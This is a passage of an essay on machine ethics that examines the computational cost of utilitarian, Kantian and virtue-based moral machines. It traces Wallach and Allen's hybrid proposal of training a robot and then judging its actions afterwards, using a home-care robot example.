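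Earlier studies reached different results on this. In *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, Stenseke and Balkenius describe a 2005 analysis by Reynolds in which both consequentialism and deontology needed exponential time in the worst case. Lindner and colleagues found in 2020 that checking a plan against deontological rules takes time proportional to the plan's size, while the utilitarian check is PSPACE-complete. These results may not conflict, since Reynolds studied how to evaluate actions and Lindner's group studied how to evaluate ready-made plans. The 2020 result is encouraging for an engineer only if the rules are already settled.

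For virtue ethics, which asks what character an agent should have, Stenseke analyses only the ability to learn. A robot that has already learned what to do in a situation can act immediately, so the cost moves to training. One standard formula gives the number of examples needed as

n = (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ),

where |H| is the number of rules the learner considers, ε the error rate it may have afterwards, and δ the chance that it does worse than that. For a million candidate rules, a 5% error rate and a 1% chance of failure, n is about 370. If the learner considers every possible way of sorting the million situations above into "wake" and "don't wake", n rises to about 14.5 million. Learning is feasible when designers narrow down the candidates in advance, and the formula applies only if a correct rule is still among them. Even with enough examples, finding a rule that fits them can be NP-hard.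 Stenseke grants that deep learning often works much better in practice than theory can explain.

Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible" and that developers should aim for the best that limited resources allow. This supports Allen's doubts about carrying out a theory in full, but it doesn't rule out a good robot. Most of the results are about worst cases, and many of the problems become easy when they are small or have a helpful structure. Stenseke points out that anyone who relies on approximation has to say how far from the best is acceptable. For example, a robot may provide half a minute less care than the best plan would, but it may not take a 1% chance of giving a fatal dose.

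### An experiment with three algorithms

Stenseke and Balkenius used a simulation to test how much time a rule can save. It had ten situations, each with several possible acts. Every act had a fixed value, a whole number chosen at random between −40 and +40, which the program could obtain only by trying the act.

The first algorithm, ConsExplore, tries every act in a situation and records its value. Whenever the situation recurs, it compares all the recorded values and chooses the best act. ConsExploit settles for any act it already knows has a positive value. ConsExploreDeo explores like ConsExplore, but once it has found the best act, it saves a rule of the form "if situation X, do action Y". Each algorithm made 300 decisions. The researchers counted steps rather than seconds and gave every step equal weight.

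All three algorithms approached their best average after about 100 decisions. ConsExploit was much faster than ConsExplore but reached only satisfactory values. ConsExploreDeo reached the best values with a twentieth of ConsExplore's resources. This result supports the view that an agent can stop calculating without doing worse. It also fits Railton's kind of consequentialism well, because the program adopts a rule based on its consequences and then follows that rule.

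The saving depends on the same situations recurring. Suppose a full search takes 100 steps and looking up a saved rule takes 2. If the program searches on the first visit to a situation and uses the rule after that, 30 visits take 158 steps instead of 3,000, but two visits take 102 instead of 200. The simulated values also never change, whereas a patient's condition does, so a program may keep applying a saved rule after it has stopped being the best. And a program can try an act worth −40 in a simulation without hurting anybody, but a robot that learned which drug is fatal by trying it on patients would kill someone.

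### How much a short calculation can lose

*Bounded Morality*, the framework by Kanwal and colleagues, offers a way to measure what an agent loses by stopping early. It represents people as points in a network, with links between those who affect each other. Breadth, b, is the number of points and links that the agent keeps track of, and depth, H, is the number of steps it looks ahead. In their simplified model, an agent with budget B must satisfy

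αb + βbHᵖ ≤ B,

where α and β are costs and p is at least 1. If α, β and p are all 1 and the budget is 1,000, an agent with a breadth of 10 can look 99 steps ahead, but one with a breadth of 100 can look only 9.

They call the loss "regret" and define it as the value of the best possible action minus the value of the one the agent chose. In their example, a moderator of an online network deals with two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" between them. The moderator can sanction only the extremists or the connector as well. Over two steps, sanctioning all three has the higher value, at −0.088 against −0.297. But resentment of the sanctions fades slowly, and over ten steps sanctioning all three has the lower value, at −0.715 against −0.581. Over an endless future the values are −0.955 and −0.634, so a moderator that looks only two steps ahead and sanctions all three has a regret of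 about 0.32. A moderator that treats the extremists and the connector as one group has the same regret however far ahead it looks, because it can't sanction them separately.

The example supports both sides. Looking two steps ahead leads to the wrong choice, so some limited calculations aren't enough, but looking ten steps ahead is enough to find the action that is best over an infinite future. Kanwal and colleagues also treat ethical theories as different ways to use limited computation. Utilitarianism uses it to include many people, contractualism (which asks whether an act can be justified to each person it affects) to think hard about a few, and virtue ethics to train in advance. They call these descriptions caricatures, and the framework doesn't show which theory is correct.

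The model also assumes away part of the original problem. The moderator in the example knows exactly how people influence one another, and the model discounts later effects by multiplying them by a factor below 1 at every step. With a factor of 0.9, an effect 50 steps away counts for about half of 1%. Standard utilitarianism has no such discount. Without one, the infinite sum that defines the best action may not converge to any value, in which case a shorter calculation has nothing to approximate.

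## How the argument entered Moral Machines

In *Moral Machines*, Wallach and Allen accepted that a robot can't work through a whole ethical theory before it acts. They proposed training the robot to react acceptably, then using explicit ethical principles to judge what it had done and correct the training. The doubts about calculation behind this proposal go back to Allen's work in the early 2000s. Later papers cite "Calculated Morality" only briefly, so its contribution is hard to establish.

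### Citations of the 2002 paper

Wallach, Allen and Smit put the paper in the reference list of their 2008 article on bottom-up and top-down approaches, but the entry doesn't show which claim it was meant to support. They had presented an earlier version of the article at a workshop in Stresa, Italy, in 2005, and AAAI (2005), an American association for artificial intelligence research, included an earlier version in its autumn symposium papers.

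Wallach, Franklin and Allen give a more informative citation in their 2010 paper, *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*. They list several names for the new field and credit "Computational Ethics" to Allen's 2002 paper, although the phrase was already a keyword of the 2000 paper. They cite the 2000 paper instead when they discuss programming Kant's test or utilitarianism into a computer.

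Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) include "Calculated Morality" in a group of works that distinguish top-down from bottom-up approaches. Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011), in *Consciousness and Ethics*, instead trace the two approaches to a 1991 paper by Gips and to the 2000 paper. Allen and colleagues also cite the 2000 paper, not the 2002 one, for their claim about intractability.

None of these citations connects a particular argument about computation with the 2002 paper. Allen may well have made such an argument there, but the documented source for the book's argument is the 2000 paper.

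### The verdict on utilitarian and Kantian machines

Speed was only one of Wallach and Allen's reasons for doubting top-down machines. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes another, that reducing ethics to a consistent principle is "suspect, given the complex intuitions people have about right and wrong".

Wallach, in *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, illustrates these intuitions with a runaway train that will kill five workers. Most people would switch it to a track where it kills one. But if the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the train's path, few people say they would. A program that only counted deaths would treat the two cases alike, however fast it ran. A utilitarian can reply that the intuitions are mistaken, so the example is a good argument against a utilitarian machine only if the machine is meant to act in ways most people find acceptable.

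Allen and Wallach didn't think learning was enough either. In the Austrian interview, Allen said that learning systems can respond to new situations with limited information, but that it is often unclear why a complex system acted as it did. Wallach added in 2009 that existing learning algorithms fell short of what even very young children can do. Machine learning has since improved enormously, so Wallach's complaint is now much more dated than Allen's.

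Wallach and Allen's solution drew on Aristotle. *Merging Top‐Down and Bottom‐Up* (2009), the book's eighth chapter, presents virtues as a hybrid of the two approaches, because people can describe a virtue such as honesty explicitly but seem to acquire it through experience. The chapter considers using neural networks to train machines in a similar way. Allen illustrates why rules alone are not enough with "never borrow a tool without asking", which has more exceptions than anyone could list. Similarly, the robot at the bedside should break the rule "never wake a patient who has asked to sleep" if there is a fire.

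### A night with the hybrid robot

Suppose the designers start with records of 5,000 nights on which good nurses either woke a patient for a tablet or let the patient sleep. The robot learns to connect features of each situation, such as the drug and the patient's recent sleep, with what the nurses did. At ten o'clock, the trained network takes in the same features, and a fraction of a second later the robot wakes the patient. It does this without forecasting the next day or testing a maxim, so the number of possible histories doesn't matter.

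The robot keeps a record of what it sensed, what it did and what followed. In the morning the patient is tired and annoyed, and explains that yesterday's request not to be disturbed was meant to cover the tablet too. The robot now has all day to examine the record using its principles. One is about wellbeing, and under it the robot compares the lost sleep with the risk of a late dose. Another is about respecting what the patient wants.

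If the robot concludes that it acted wrongly, it adds that night's case to its training examples with the corrected response and trains again. It is then more likely to let the patient sleep when it receives a similar request. Allen also allowed for correcting the principles. For instance, a robot that had learned to deliver every dose on time might make an exception for tablets that can safely wait until morning.

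Allen thought human morality worked in much the same way, with pride, regret and shame strengthening or weakening our dispositions. He rejected the slogan "shoot first, ask questions later" because we often have time to ask some questions before acting. We have to ask the rest afterwards, and the answers help us react better next time.

### What judging afterwards saves

At ten o'clock, there were far more ways events could unfold than the robot could examine. By morning, one of them had happened, so the robot could check the record to see whether the patient fell asleep again instead of estimating the probability.

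That is only half of what the robot needs, though. To judge whether waking the patient was right, it must compare what happened with what would have happened if it had let the patient sleep, and there is no record of the alternative. The effects on the friend's grandchildren are also still unknown in the morning. Judging afterwards makes the calculation much smaller, but it becomes manageable only if the robot limits itself to fairly near effects, and a strict utilitarian would still call that incomplete.

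Luck can also mislead the robot. In the earlier example, letting the patient sleep was the worse choice, averaging −3 against −2 for waking, but nine times out of ten it would end without harm. A robot that retrained itself on each night's result would usually learn to favor the worse choice.

Counting crises over many nights would eventually correct this, but only after serious harm. The two choices are equally good when the risk of a crisis, which counts as a loss of 30 units, is 2/30, or about 6.7%. To tell a 10% risk from a 6.7% risk with reasonable confidence (a gap of two standard errors), the robot would need about 320 late doses, and around 32 of them would end in a crisis. It would be better to estimate the risk from existing medical evidence and have the robot evaluate its choice by the risk it faced, not by how the night turned out.

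If a home-care robot gives a patient a fatal dose, retraining it helps only later patients, so some mistakes have to be caught before the robot acts. The roboticist Ronald Arkin's design for military robots does this with an "ethical governor", which checks an action immediately before the robot takes it. Allen said his own proposal was closer to another of Arkin's components, the "ethical adaptor", which updates the robot's constraints after a violation. But Arkin treated the rules themselves, such as the Geneva Conventions, as known and fixed, whereas Allen wanted a machine that could revise its principles. A home-care robot could use both approaches, with a fixed limit on doses and a revisable response to sleeping patients.

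### What retraining leaves unsolved

Allen called the retraining "a very hard problem" and conceded that it might be where the project becomes science fiction. One difficulty is deciding what to correct. Suppose waking the patient satisfies the principle of wellbeing but violates the principle of respect. Allen held that duties, consequences and dispositions are all relevant and that none is paramount, but training needs a definite target, and conflicting principles don't supply one. The designers could rank the principles, but the ranking would be a top-down theory of the kind that Wallach and Allen had found inadequate. They could also ask a person to decide each conflict, which would work, but then the machine wouldn't be making the hardest part of the judgment.

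Wallach, Franklin and Allen tried to fill in some of the mechanism with LIDA, a model of human cognition that Franklin's team had developed. LIDA runs through five to ten cycles a second and selects an action in each. Small programs first search the current situation for particular features. In the robot, one might detect the request for quiet and another the prescription. Programs that find related information form coalitions. The strongest coalition's information goes out to the rest of the system, which selects an action in response. More complex decisions take many cycles, and later reflection can change the reactions.

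Wallach and colleagues described the goal as taking account of as much ethically relevant information as possible in the time available. A robot could meet that standard, though it could never carry out Bentham's theory in full. But it could detect both the request and the prescription and still be unable to determine which should take priority.

### The objection from engineering

The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thought Wallach and Allen had approached top-down design too much like philosophers. An engineer could start with something narrower than a complete ethical theory, as Pereira and Saptawijaya did in 2007. They took judgments that people from varied backgrounds share about trolley cases, found them consistent with the principle of double effect, and wrote that principle as a logic program.

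The principle distinguishes harm that is a side effect of doing good from harm that is the means of doing it. Switching the train kills the lone worker as a side effect, since the five would be saved even if that track were empty. Pushing the man off the bridge uses his body to stop the train. A program that applies the principle can tell the two cases apart and give reasons that people can follow.

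This is a good answer to the claim that our intuitions are too complex for a consistent principle, at least in these cases. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about information, because the programmer of a trolley case already knows where the tracks lead and who will die, while a home-care robot would have to work out what harm each act might do. Still, designers can supply much of that information in advance if the robot has only a few tasks, and the complexity results are also less of an obstacle for small problems.

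The reviewer also objected, among other things, that lack of time does not always justify leaving humans out of decisions. Wallach and Allen used "(ro)bots" for both physical robots and software, and argued for moral machines partly from the 2003 power blackout in the United States, when automatic systems shut down plants too quickly for people to intervene. The reviewer countered that a program that collects personal data for a company rarely has to decide in seconds, so the company can wait for a human.

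Not every robot needs to be autonomous. Surgical robots work under a surgeon's control, and lifts avoid trolley problems because their shafts keep people out of the way. The robot at the bedside could call a nurse and ask. That would often be the best design, but it wouldn't work in a home with no nurse on call. Allen and colleagues had written in 2006 that people would need to intervene more if artificial moral agents proved to have clear limits.

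The reviewer also saw little reason to model a machine's morality on a human's. A soldier may sometimes kill in self-defence, but a robot is expendable and can't claim the same right. Dogs might be a better model, since we trust them to follow some rules while their owners remain responsible. Allen also suggested, in the Austrian interview, that animals could show what is possible for machines that aren't full moral agents, and in 2011 Wallach and colleagues accepted that machines in constrained settings may not need human-like faculties. Allen and Wallach differed from the reviewer mainly in wanting to plan for machines that would operate outside those settings.

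### Allen's later views

By 2011 Allen was giving ethical theories an even smaller part in the decision itself. In *The Future of Moral Machines*, an essay for the *New York Times*, he argued that machine morality deserved serious thought even though machines that could follow moral principles still seemed remote. In an online discussion, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy objected that following principles shouldn't be the goal. Juries, he said, can recognise negligence case by case without any general criteria for it, and we want machines to have a similar ability to pick the appropriate response.

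In reply, Allen restored two sentences that had been cut in editing. According to these, the main role of ethical theories may be to supply dimensions for judging actions afterwards, "without requiring that these principles be active reasons for real-time decisions". Allen now treated maximising wellbeing as a rule of thumb and denied that any higher principle could settle conflicts between such rules. This resembles Bales's distinction between a standard of rightness and a decision procedure, except that Bales was defending a single standard and Allen now had several. Allen's position removes the need to calculate everything before acting, but makes it harder to say what the robot should learn when the standards disagree.

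Allen returned to the hybrid approach in the 2022 Carnegie Council podcast, while discussing Delphi, a program from the Allen Institute for AI (no connection with Colin Allen). Users typed in a situation, and Delphi gave a moral verdict based on what it had learned from human judgments. It rated mashing potatoes "violently" to feed one's children as unacceptable, but genocide as acceptable if that would save a certain number of people. Allen complained that the developers had rejected the top-down approach and gone straight to the bottom-up one without considering a hybrid, which he said had been on the agenda since the 2000 paper.

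The examples show that Delphi was easily misled by wording. They don't show that learning alone must fail, since a better-trained program might get both right. A written principle against harming people wouldn't necessarily have helped either, because Delphi would still have had to recognise that mashing a potato hurts nobody.

Allen was also working with Brett Karlan, a postdoctoral researcher, on what they called "machine wisdom", and they published an article on engineered wisdom in 2022. By wisdom they meant understanding the limits of one's own knowledge, and they wanted it at every stage from the first idea for a product to its use. Allen suggested, for example, that buyers of self-driving cars could train in a simulator, as pilots do, for situations where the software is likely to fail. A family could prepare for a home-care robot in the same way. This makes the people around the machine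 partly responsible for catching mistakes.

Developers of language models now routinely combine examples with written principles. In January 2026 Anthropic published a long "constitution" for its Claude models, and said that the models use it to write training examples and rank possible responses. This resembles the part of the hybrid proposal in which explicit principles are used to judge trained responses and further training corrects them. But developers mostly apply these principles to text during training. Allen wanted an agent that would retrain itself when it learned, perhaps much later, that it had harmed someone, and a language model usually never learns the results of its advice.
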